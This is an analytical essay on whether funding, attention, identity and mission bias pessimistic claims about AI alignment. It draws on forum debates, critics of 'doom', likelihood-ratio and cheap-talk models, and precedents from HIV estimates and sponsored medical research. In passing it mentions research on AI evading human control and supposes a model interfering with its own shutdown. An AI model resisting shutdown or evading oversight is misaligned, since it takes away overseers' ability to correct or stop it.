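# Do Funding, Attention and Mission Bias Pessimistic Claims About AI Alignment?

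## What is the charge against pessimists about alignment, and who makes it?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Researchers disagree about how well this work is going. Some of them, and a growing number of commentators and campaigners, make pessimistic claims, which are public statements that alignment research is failing, too slow, or unlikely to succeed before companies build much more capable AI. Instead of discussing the research, their critics often make the incentive charge, which is the accusation that these claims deserve less trust because the people who make them gain from doing so.

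A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2026 contains most of the charge and most of the replies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and many donors and staff in AI safety belong to it. In January a member reposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that attacks the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit founded in 2000. The three essayists founded Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work in the economy.

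That last fact bothered a commenter named Nick Laing, who found the essay's arguments reasonable but could not read them in good faith, given how the writers make their living. Yarrow Bouchard replied the same day that this logic "cuts both ways," because MIRI's "business model" relies on the opposite story. Bouchard argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low, the donations that pay their salaries would very likely stop. Bouchard thought the two men depended more on their story than the Mechanize founders did on theirs, because an engineer who improves AI systems can switch to making them safer, while experience of MIRI's kind of work doesn't transfer to much else.

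Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, disagreed with nearly every step of the argument. He wrote that the salaries were unremarkable for the AI industry. He also thought donors who shared Yudkowsky's outlook would probably keep giving to a less gloomy MIRI, and might give more, since it would be closer to mainstream opinion. Barnett, he added, would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. A commenter called David T thought this was the wrong comparison because AI pays well on both sides of the argument. He saw the real pay gap as between people with strong views about AI and people with strong views about malaria or factory farming. Barnett called the idea that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views "very weak" and said that people's social circles influence their views far more than pay does.

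Bouchard then explained that the point was to show how easy it is to make this sort of accusation against people you disagree with, not to accuse anyone. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle the factual dispute. Bouchard and Kwa disagree about what would happen to a prominent pessimist who changed his mind, and neither offered much evidence beyond salary figures and guesses about donors.

### Which claims, and which speakers

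Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong pessimistic claim when they write that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own," whatever the training method. Yudkowsky gave a milder one in the forum discussion, where he recalled declaring in the early 2020s that technical work on alignment would not finish in time. Warnings that AI will destroy jobs or that criminals will misuse it are a different kind of claim. Critics tend to call all of these "doom," so some of their evidence has little to do with alignment.

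The pessimists in question work outside the AI companies. The Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes them. Some are independent commentators, such as Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety for more than 300,000 YouTube subscribers. Others work at research nonprofits such as MIRI and Palisade Research. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, launched Palisade to study how AI can evade human control. Still others work at campaign groups such as ControlAI, a British group that pays for collaborations with popular video makers, and the Future of Life Institute, which has funded about thirty projects to produce AI safety content.

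In a separate charge, Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses the AI companies themselves of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Even if the charge is true, a company's wish to sell products or shape regulation is not evidence about the motives of a nonprofit that wants the company to stop.

### How critics have stated the charge

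Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, wrote one of the more careful versions of the charge in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter for Halloween 2024 in his newsletter The Batch. He listed five incentives for "doomsaying." Large AI companies want rules that burden their competitors. Entrepreneurs want investors to think that anything so dangerous must be valuable. Frightening statements are an easy way to get attention. They also let a company or a legislator pose as a savior, and they help people who hope to sell compliance services once a law passes. Most of these incentives apply to companies, and attention is the one that clearly applies to independent critics and nonprofits too.

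Ng also described how a person might become an alarmist without deciding to. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives praise or attention for it, and makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, the speaker feels obliged to stay consistent with earlier statements, a tendency psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. Ng said he had watched this happen, though he named no cases. He then warned that the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess," and said he therefore usually argues about the effects of a policy rather than about personalities. In a later letter, *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, he said he respected anyone with a sincere fear of extinction and directed his criticism at organizations that survey the public to find messages that turn people against AI.

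Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology journalism, focuses more on institutions. In December 2023, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she drew attention to Elon Musk's part in funding the Future of Life Institute. She argues more fully in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that two overlapping movements are behind the warnings: effective altruism and the "rationality" community, which grew around the forum LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing. In her account, a few rich donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, made possible the spread of hundreds of organizations devoted to existential risk from AI. Journalists then passed on the warnings, partly because readers prefer bad news, and rarely mentioned who had funded them. Elsewhere she has called the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

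Weiss-Blatt asks reporters only to say who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who funds the work, not to denounce every claim. But she also writes that the validity of the scenarios "hardly matters" compared with keeping up the collective storyline. If she means that the believers don't much care whether the scenarios are true, a map of donors cannot show that.

David Sacks made the charge famous in November 2025, while he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research and blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by a billion dollars. As evidence, Sacks pointed to a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but 39% of Americans, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money."

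He singled out Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grantmaker, which was renamed Coefficient Giving that month. A spokesperson replied that the organization believes technology has drastically improved human life, that AI has enormous potential and "some unprecedented risks," and that it supports nonpartisan work on managing them. This reply addresses the accusation of gloom better than the one about money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious is no argument against the risk. He added that most of the public's worries are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' worries.

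Adelstein's second point seriously weakens Sacks's version. Two countries can differ in their feelings about AI for many reasons, and if donors had manufactured American distrust, Americans would probably repeat the donors' message. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, The Inquirer reported. Opinion may have changed since. By September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, according to a *Politico* poll cited by Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Neither figure shows whether the campaigners are right about alignment, or even whether they believe what they say.

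The most detailed recent accusation is Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in October in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Much of the case concerns an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies signed in July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organizational support, and Wang traces the people behind them to effective altruism. One of Guidelight's leaders has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, spoke at one of its conferences in 2016 and later worked for a grantmaker that had taken money from Bankman-Fried. These ties seem good evidence that the organizers knew one another and shared a worldview, but they are much weaker evidence of anything improper, because people who sincerely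 shared a fear would also join the same forum, work at the same places and help with the same letter.

### What pessimists stand to gain

The critics allege four rewards. It helps to consider them separately, because a person may have plenty of one and none of another.

The simplest charge is about money. Donors who think AI may end humanity pay for work by people who agree, so a researcher who changes their mind risks losing a salary or a grant. Bouchard makes this argument about MIRI. Ng's charge is about attention. He argues that a frightening forecast brings interviews, followers and invitations that a dull one would not. Attention can matter a great deal to someone who has no donors.

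Identity works as a reward because, in a circle where everyone takes the danger for granted, members who share the fear keep their friends and standing, while doubters may lose them. Barnett thinks this pressure is stronger than money. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert describes staff at AI companies working with "religious energy" in surroundings that would distort anyone's view of technical progress. He blames few of them individually. The same pressure could affect people outside the companies.

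The last reward is mission. An organization may adopt a strategy that makes sense only if alignment research cannot succeed in time. One example is halt advocacy, campaigning for governments to stop AI development beyond some level of capability. Good news about alignment threatens such an organization's purpose, even when neither funding nor attention is at stake. Staff who have spent years on the strategy have a reason to find the news unconvincing.

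### Lying, motivated belief and selection

Critics also slide between three accusations of very different strength.

The harshest charge is that pessimists say what they do not believe. To support it, a critic would need something like private messages that contradict the public statements, testimony from former colleagues, or conduct that makes no sense for someone who held the belief. The better-known accusers mostly do not go this far. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, wrote a scathing piece, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), about a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Goertzel still says the man's fear appears "heartfelt." He complains that an organized network stage-managed the publicity. That may be true, and it may be a good reason to doubt that the story was as spontaneous as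 it looked, but people also plan publicity for things they believe.

A second accusation is that pessimists believe their claims because they benefit from believing them. This is motivated reasoning, in which a person sincerely reaches the conclusion they have reason to want. Sincerity therefore doesn't rule it out, and it is more useful to ask whether a person became more pessimistic after the money or the audience arrived, and whether people with the same knowledge and weaker rewards read the same results more optimistically. Barnett defended himself by pointing out that he had argued against AI risk for years before he had a company to profit from it, and Bouchard granted that similar evidence counts in Yudkowsky's favor. But another commenter, Nick K., noted that motivated reasoning involves deceiving oneself and protecting a coherent story about who one is, so a person might give up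 a lot to keep a belief and still hold it for bad reasons.

The mildest accusation is that the field may hire, fund and promote people who were already pessimists, without changing anyone's mind. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, satirizes this by imagining that drone safety had developed the same way. Instead of paying aviation experts to study collisions with passenger jets, society pays new graduates and eccentric bloggers vast sums to think about superintelligent dogs flying drones into people, a scenario they all already consider likely.

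That is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who joins, stays in or gets funded by a group. If funding went to worried researchers, the agreement of a hundred of them would be weaker evidence than it looks, even if each is sincere and reasons well. To establish this, a critic needs to know who applied for grants and jobs as well as who got them, and whether equally qualified people with more hopeful views were turned away or left. Weiss-Blatt's map of donors and organizations fits this version of the charge best, but it covers only those who got funding. A field that funded good work regardless of its conclusions could produce a similar map if most of the people who cared enough to apply were already worried.

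### What the accusers have at stake

The people who make the charge have incomes, audiences and causes of their own. Sacks worked in venture capital before joining the government, and after leaving his White House post he launched a super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit, to work on AI. The Inquirer also describes super PACs, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump, that call people in AI safety "doomers". The Trump administration wants to keep AI regulation from being considered, and Nolan and Forlini interpret its attacks on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation.

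Ng's company teaches people to build AI, and he told his readers that he strongly supports the AI community and open source. Weiss-Blatt presented her Freethink essay as a small portion of a forthcoming book. Émile Torres, who attacks effective altruism from a very different direction from Sacks, asks for paid subscriptions partway through *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), saying 97 more would cover the year's bills. Barnett acknowledged on the forum that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does from his.

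## When do a speaker's incentives count against what the speaker says?

If having a stake in the outcome disqualified a speaker, almost nobody could speak about alignment, including those who accuse others of bias. Dismissing speakers for their stake is, in its simplest form, the genetic fallacy, which means accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of its source. One example is "Yudkowsky earns his living from pessimism, so alignment must be going well," which fails because his salary has no effect on how AI systems behave.

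The circumstantial ad hominem is closely related. It attacks an argument by pointing to the arguer's situation. Textbooks disagree about what the term covers. The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, notes that some use it for an accusation of self-interest or dogmatic bias, which would include the charge that a speaker's incentives bias their claims. Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, uses it more narrowly for attacks on people whose conduct contradicts their advice, but his way of testing such attacks works for both kinds. His standard example is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity, but the parent might have good evidence that smoking is harmful, such as a diseased lung, and that evidence is equally strong whoever presents it.

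Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, says the critic should ask whether the original argument depends on the arguer's credibility at all, and whether the personal attack concludes only that the arguer is less credible or that the arguer's conclusion is false. The first conclusion is often reasonable, but the second almost never follows.

Hitchcock goes further and argues that there is no ad hominem fallacy, because people who attack a speaker are rarely trying to prove the speaker's conclusion false. When Brigitte Bardot campaigned against the Canadian seal hunt, a fur industry executive replied with a list of her convictions for inciting hatred. News reports had given none of her arguments, only an appeal from a famous person, so her standing was a fair target. This seems right about many real disputes, but it may be too generous about how audiences respond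 to such attacks. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognize that it is irrelevant.

### Which alignment claims rest on trust?

Suppose Palisade reports that a model interfered with its own shutdown in a certain share of trials, and releases the prompts and code. Other researchers can rerun the trials, and Palisade's donors have no influence over what those researchers find. Similarly, if someone argues that a training method rewards a model for appearing honest, a reader can look for a faulty step in the argument without knowing who made it.

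Yudkowsky's declaration that technical work on alignment would not finish in time is closer to testimony. He has published reasons for his pessimism, but his forecast also depends on his sense of how hard the remaining problems are and how fast researchers are moving, which nobody else can reproduce. The same is true of a former employee's report that colleagues have privately lost hope, or a commentator's summary of a year of papers as "no real progress." The speaker's incentives matter in these cases because the listener is relying on the speaker.

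Many claims fall in between. A legislator can't repeat Palisade's experiment, so its result is also testimony to the legislator, at least until someone with different interests repeats it. A group can also mislead with correct results. If it runs ten experiments and publicizes only the two alarming ones, both results will hold up when checked. Economists model this situation by assuming that the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these models with models of ordinary talk. It is therefore useful to ask such a group what other experiments it ran.

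### How much weight does an incentive remove?

Probability can show how much an incentive should matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is off track, and a neutral group studies the question. The group has a 90% chance of saying "off track" if that is true, and a 20% chance of saying it mistakenly if alignment is fine.

The weight of the group's statement is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the group is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5. Under Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies their starting odds by this ratio, so even odds become 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

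Suppose the group has an incentive to be pessimistic. It almost always says "off track" when there is real trouble, but it also says so with probability 0.7 when things are fine. The ratio drops to about 1.36, and the listener ends up with a 58% probability of real trouble. If the group would say the same thing whatever it found, the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 50%.

| Group | Says "off track" if true | Says "off track" if false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
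|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Has an incentive | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 58% |
| Says it regardless | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 50% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a dispute over incentives should focus on false alarms, which cause nearly all the damage. If the group with an incentive raised false alarms with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7, the listener would end at 70%. A critic who shows that a nonprofit has like-minded donors has given a reason to suspect that its false-alarm rate is high, but hasn't measured the effect of that incentive, which is much harder.

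The ratio in the last row is also the lowest that bias normally produces. For "alignment is off track" to be evidence that alignment is on track, the group would have to say it more often when it was false than when it was true, and an ordinary incentive to be gloomy doesn't produce that. Someone who decides to ignore MIRI completely should go back to the probability they would have given that claim if MIRI had never spoken. For a person who has read the research and come away worried, that could be 80%.

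A partial exception arises when a rich and highly motivated group presents weak evidence for its pessimistic view. Such a group ought to have found the best evidence available, so a listener can reasonably become more optimistic about alignment. But the listener is responding to the weak evidence, and someone has to examine that evidence to know it is weak.

Incentives also make some statements more convincing. A claim against interest is a statement that harms the speaker's finances, job or standing if people believe it. In the example, the gloomy group says "on track" with probability 0.05 if alignment is off track and 0.3 if it is fine. Hearing the group say this is therefore six times as likely if alignment is fine, which lowers the listener's belief that alignment is off track from 50% to 14%. The same statement from the neutral group would lower it to 11%. So a group's reassurances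 can deserve nearly full weight even if its warnings deserve little.

### What if several people say the same thing?

Pessimists often point out how many of them there are. If two neutral groups study the question separately and both say "off track," the listener multiplies the odds by 4.5 twice, which gives about 20 to 1, or 95%. If the second group only repeats the first, its statement adds no evidence and the listener should stay at 82%.

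Agreement among independent groups can make up for a lot of bias. Ten groups with the incentive described above, each with a ratio of only 1.36, would together bring the listener to about 95%, the same as two neutral groups. But this requires each group to make its mistakes separately, which is hard to expect of people who read the same forum, take money from the same few donors and review each other's drafts. If one shared assumption would lead all ten astray, hearing the other nine adds very little to hearing the first.

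Two groups with the same donor can still provide independent evidence. For example, two laboratories can run separate experiments, and the second result then adds to the evidence from the first. Their independence depends on whether the second group would have noticed if the first was wrong, which a signature on an open letter usually doesn't show.

### How much can a biased speaker convey?

The false-alarm rates so far are made up. Economists have tried to work out how a speaker with a known bias would behave, and how a sensible listener would respond. They start with cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that the listener cannot check.

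Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its simplest version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here it stands for how badly alignment is going, from 0 (very well) to 1 (hopelessly). The speaker knows the number and sends a message. The listener then forms an estimate and wants it to be as close to the truth as possible. The speaker wants the estimate to exceed the truth by an amount b, and both know b.

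Even a small bias prevents a speaker from credibly reporting precise figures. Suppose b is 0.1. If the listener took every figure at face value, a speaker who knew that the truth was 0.4 would report 0.5. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1, the speaker would add more to compensate, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the speaker says only whether the truth is below or above some cut, c. A listener who hears "below" will estimate the middle of the lower range, c/2. A listener who hears "above" will estimate the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. This arrangement is stable only if a speaker who finds the truth exactly at the cut doesn't care which message to send. The estimate that this speaker would like, c + b, must then lie halfway between the two estimates on offer:

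c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the listener estimates 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above." Suppose a speaker knows that the truth is 0.2 and wants the listener to believe 0.3. Saying "above" would raise the listener's estimate to 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is. The speaker therefore truthfully says "below," because saying "above" would exaggerate by more than they want.

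When the speaker's bias, b, is 0.1, there isn't room for a third message. Wolitzky (2024) shows in his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, that each message's range must be 4b longer than the one below it. Three ranges would therefore need a total length of more than 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long. When b reaches 0.25, there isn't room for two messages, and a single message conveys nothing. When b is 0.05, there is room for three, and Heller (2026) calculates in *Cheap talk and strategic communication* that the cuts between their ranges fall at about 0.13 and 0.47.

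Even two messages help the listener a good deal. In Heller's table, the listener's average squared error falls from 0.083 with no information to 0.031 when b is 0.1, a drop of nearly two-thirds. The reassuring message is more precise, because "below 0.3" narrows the truth to less than a third of the scale, while "above 0.3" could mean anything from mildly worrying to hopeless. So when a known pessimist says that alignment is going badly, the listener learns mainly that it isn't going very well, and little about how serious the problems are.

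The bias limit of 0.25 applies to one round of talk. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (*Straight Talk*, 2017) study longer conversations in which chance partly decides whether the talk continues. These conversations can convey some information up to a bias of about 0.35.

A speaker who always wants the same response is a harder case. If a campaign group wants the public as alarmed as possible whatever the facts are, then in the model nothing it says about the overall level of danger can be informative. It might still be informative on other questions. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants to sell one of them and doesn't care which. Buyers should ignore the seller's praise, but telling them truthfully which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a group that wants general alarm could be a good guide to which of two alignment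 methods is more promising. Wolitzky doubts how robust this result is, since even a slight preference for one of the goods might determine what the seller says. A nonprofit that works on one of the two methods would have such a preference.

Listeners in the model are also harder to mislead than real ones. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, point out that the model contains no liars, because lying requires words with an agreed meaning and its messages have none until speaker and listener settle on a use for them. The listener knows the speaker's bias and corrects for it, so the speaker never fools the listener on average. A newspaper reader who doesn't know who funds an expert can't make that correction. This is a good argument for Weiss-Blatt's request that journalists report who funds the people they quote, and it holds even if those people are all right. The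 speaker in the model also knows the truth, whereas nobody knows how badly alignment is going, so a real pessimist can also mislead people through an honest mistake.

### What does a costly act prove?

A claim is easier to believe when the speaker backs it with an act that would be too costly for someone who didn't mean it. Economists call such an act a costly signal. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which applied it to hiring. Employers want able workers but cannot see ability, and anyone can claim to have it. Education can signal ability even if it adds nothing to a worker's productivity, as in the version of the model described in the lecture slides *Signaling*. For this to work, according to LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009), the signal must cost less for more productive workers.

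Suppose employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1. The effort of earning a degree is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for an able person and 1.5 for a less able person. The able person gains by studying, since 2 minus 0.75 is more than 1. The less able person would end up with only 0.5, so does better without a degree. Employers can then treat the degree as proof of ability, even though it taught nothing useful.

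Resigning from an AI company, as some pessimists have done, can also be evidence that people believe their own warnings, because leaving is a smaller sacrifice for someone who believes them. A researcher who thinks the company is heading for a catastrophe gives up a salary for work that now seems wrong, and shares that may never be worth anything. A colleague who thinks the work is safe would expect to lose a fortune by leaving. But if a resignation brings fame, a book contract or a job the person prefers, it is a smaller sacrifice than the lost salary suggests, and therefore weaker evidence.

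A resignation can't show that the belief behind it is correct, because resigning is equally hard for people who are right about alignment and people who are just as convinced but wrong. If one in twenty convinced pessimists resigns whether or not the conviction is true, then once a listener accepts that the person is convinced, the resignation has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it gives no further evidence that the person is right. Even a bet on alignment would show only confidence until it was settled.

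Still, ruling out dishonesty helps, because the listener then knows that the speaker is sincere. How much weight a sincere judgment deserves depends on what the speaker was in a position to know. An engineer who resigned after years of testing models has seen more of how they behave than one who resigned after reading a book.

### Which came first, the belief or the reward?

The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed the evidence on how wishes affect the conclusions of sincere people in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer. People with the second wish still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, but the wish biases which memories and rules come to mind. For example, someone who wants to believe they will succeed academically may recall more past successes than failures. They feel objective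 because they don't notice that they could have used other things they know to build the opposite case.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect against motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan said that it affects careful, systematic thinking as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists sometimes show it. He added that this ought to humble us, unless we see it only in people who disagree with us.

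Kunda also found limits to the effect. People give up a conclusion they want when they can't build a reasonable case for it, and strong arguments often force them to accept unwelcome ones. In several of the experiments she reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on stereotypes and first impressions, although accountability did not reduce every kind of error. This suggests that incentives should distort views about alignment most where the evidence is thin, as in forecasts about systems that nobody has built, and least where a result is clear and hostile experts will read the paper.

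Kunda reports that, for many years, critics of research on motivated reasoning pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed, not because they wanted them to be true. The charge that incentives bias pessimists has the same weakness, because showing that pessimists benefit from their view doesn't show that they hold it for that reason.

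Timing can help distinguish the explanations. If pessimists are lying, their public statements should change when the rewards do, while their private views stay the same. If their reasoning is motivated, the reward or the prospect of it should come first, and the belief should follow in private as well as in public. Ng's story of the commentator who grows more alarmed after each round of praise fits this pattern. If selection is the explanation, the belief should come before the grant or job.

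This means that one of the most common defenses of pessimists, that they were worried for years before anyone paid them, is only partial. Such a history is strong evidence that they are not lying for money and that money did not motivate the belief, but we would also expect it if funders chose people who were already worried. Suppose that 100 researchers study alignment, each as reliable as the neutral group above. About 90 of them will say alignment is off track if it is, and about 20 will say so even if it is fine. A funder who wants pessimists and has ten jobs to offer can fill all ten in either case. All ten will have sincerely reached their conclusion before seeing any money, but a listener who hears only from them learns nothing from their agreement.

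Each case therefore calls for a different remedy. A listener who catches a speaker lying should stop relying on that speaker's word. Motivated reasoning is a reason to discount judgment calls more than measurements. Selection is mostly a reason to seek out the other 90 researchers instead of counting how many speakers agree.

It can be hard to tell whether a belief came before the rewards for holding it, because the rewards arrive at different times. A researcher may have become a pessimist after making friends in a community that admired pessimism but before earning a first salary in the field. That timing would rule out money as the cause of the pessimism, but community standing could still be a cause.

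## Have funded advocates in other fields overstated their problems?

Nobody has measured how often AI safety groups raise false alarms. In some other fields, researchers later collected better data, so we can see how far off earlier claims were and whether money or a good cause explains the error. Perhaps the closest parallel is the count of people living with HIV, because the organization that published the figures also raised money to fight the disease.

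### The count of people living with HIV

In 2006 UNAIDS, the United Nations program on AIDS, estimated that 39.5 million people were living with HIV. In 2007 a new method gave 33.2 million for that year and 32.7 million for 2006, according to WHO's *Global HIV prevalence has levelled off*. The original 2006 estimate was therefore about 21% too high. The revised figure also fell below the original range of 34.1 to 47.1 million, so the statisticians had been too confident. The estimate for 2001 was further off. UNAIDS put it at 40 million at the time, but models from 2016 put it at 30 million, according to *Producing HIV estimates* (Mahy, Brown and colleagues, 2017).

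James Chin, an epidemiologist who had worked on AIDS at the World Health Organization, accused UNAIDS of exaggeration before the big revision. Writing in the NZ Herald, he tied its fundraising success to convincing donors that the pandemic was getting worse and threatened people everywhere. In June 2007, UNAIDS's *Response to the book The AIDS Pandemic* (2007) denied that fundraising influenced the agency's data and said the agency expected further adjustments as the data improved, and the largest adjustment came five months later.

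Western aid for HIV in developing countries rose from roughly $300 million a year to $10 billion in a decade, which gave advocates an incentive to overstate the epidemic. But the error has a good technical explanation. In countries where HIV had spread through the general population, the estimates relied on blood tests of pregnant women at antenatal clinics. The clinics that supplied data were mostly in larger towns, where infection was more common. *Improved data, methods and tools for the 2007 HIV and AIDS estimates* (Ghys, Walker and colleagues, 2008) reports a comparison of 26 countries in which household surveys, which also reach remote areas, found adult infection rates about 0.8 times those at the clinics. An estimate based only on clinics would therefore be about 25% too high even if everyone involved were honest.

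India's estimates had worse problems. *Is the HIV burden in India being overestimated?* (Dandona, Lakshmi and colleagues, 2006) used a large population survey in one southern district to show that the official method gave two to three times the true number of people with HIV. That method added cases from clinics for sexually transmitted infections, which no other country did for an epidemic of this kind. Private doctors also tended to send HIV-positive patients to the public hospitals that supplied the data. After the first national survey with HIV tests, India's estimate fell from 5.7 million to 2.5 million, according to *Patterns and Distribution of HIV among Adult Men and Women in India*, which accounted for close to half of the global reduction. UNAIDS doesn't seem to have padded the Indian figure, since the government's own count was 5.2 million and left out people aged 50 and over.

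Poor data therefore explains most of the overcount. Incentives might still explain why nobody ran better surveys sooner, but that is harder to show. The Center for Global Development's *Do Figures Lie?* (2007) points out that downward adjustments had been going on for years, which doesn't look like an organization defending a number regardless of the evidence.

There is better evidence that money affected how UNAIDS described who was at risk. Elizabeth Pisani, an epidemiologist who had worked there, said in an interview for Mail & Guardian's *‘People do stupid things, that’s what spreads HIV’* (2008) that she and her colleagues knew HIV "wasn't going to rage through the billions" in the general population outside Africa. But governments disliked spending money on sex workers, gay men and drug users, so she wrote reports that persuaded politicians that "innocent wives" were in danger. Pisani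 was promoting a book, but her admission deserves considerable weight because it reflects badly on her own work and she expected it to end her career in the field.

Even Chin thought the epidemic was large. Mail & Guardian's *UN overstated Aids risk, says specialist* (2008) reports that he put the true total at just under 30 million, so by then he and UNAIDS were only about 10% apart. UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) puts deaths since the epidemic began at 44.2 million. Anyone who had dismissed AIDS as a minor problem because of the fundraising charge would have made a far bigger mistake than UNAIDS did.

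### Exaggeration for a good cause

In 2010, Mark Cope and David Allison studied errors in obesity research that poor data can't excuse, because the correct results were already in print. The economist Lusk explains in *Do Scientists Mislead?* that they picked two studies of soda consumption in which some measures of body weight showed a statistically significant effect and others didn't, so a later writer could choose which to mention. Cope and Allison then checked how papers that cited the two studies had described them.

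The American Beverage Association's *top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles* reports that fewer than a third of the citing papers described the overall findings accurately, and more than two-thirds exaggerated the evidence that drinking less soda reduces weight. The association is a trade group for drinks makers, so it had an obvious reason to publicize these figures. Mere carelessness should have produced about as many understatements as exaggerations, but exaggerations outnumbered understatements by at least two to one.

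Cope and Allison called this "white hat bias," the distortion of research "in the service of what may be perceived as righteous ends." Their test couldn't distinguish a righteous motive from a wish for grants or attention. They also chose studies that were easy to misdescribe, so the usual rate of exaggeration is probably lower than the rate they found. Soda may still make people fat even if some papers exaggerate the evidence that it does.

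*The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guidance paper for people who review health research, replies that claims of white hat bias are "considerably over-stated" and that industry sources often use such claims to present expertise as bias. It says financial conflicts do more damage. In one review it cites, industry-related studies had 57 times higher odds than independent ones of reaching a weak or null conclusion about the harm from sugary drinks.

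*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a smaller but still large effect in an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favorable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the study. None of the 16 experiments funded entirely by industry had an unfavorable result, while 7 of the other 19 did. This is strong evidence that money matters in nutrition research, but it doesn't quite show that money matters more than conviction, because these studies looked at what researchers concluded from their own work, while Cope and Allison looked at how writers described other people's work.

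### How much difference does a sponsor make?

The best-studied funding effect is in medicine, where funding biases results toward favorable findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, pooled 75 papers that compared studies paid for by the makers of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

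Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. So if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

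Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, so sloppy methods don't explain the difference. They did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. But a company can pass all of these checks and still help its product, for example by testing it against a weak alternative. Some of the difference may also not be bias, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Even if bias explained the whole difference, 50 of the 64 favorable results would have appeared anyway.

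Drug trials are only loosely comparable to alignment, so 1.27 isn't a reliable discount for every funded speaker. A drug company earns money when its trial succeeds, whereas a donor to an AI safety group doesn't normally earn anything when an alignment method fails. The group's staff are a closer match, because their salaries depend on the donation. But a trial has a written plan and a numerical result, which limit how much a sponsor can bias it, and a forecast about alignment usually has neither. The effect of funding on claims about alignment could be smaller or larger than in medicine.

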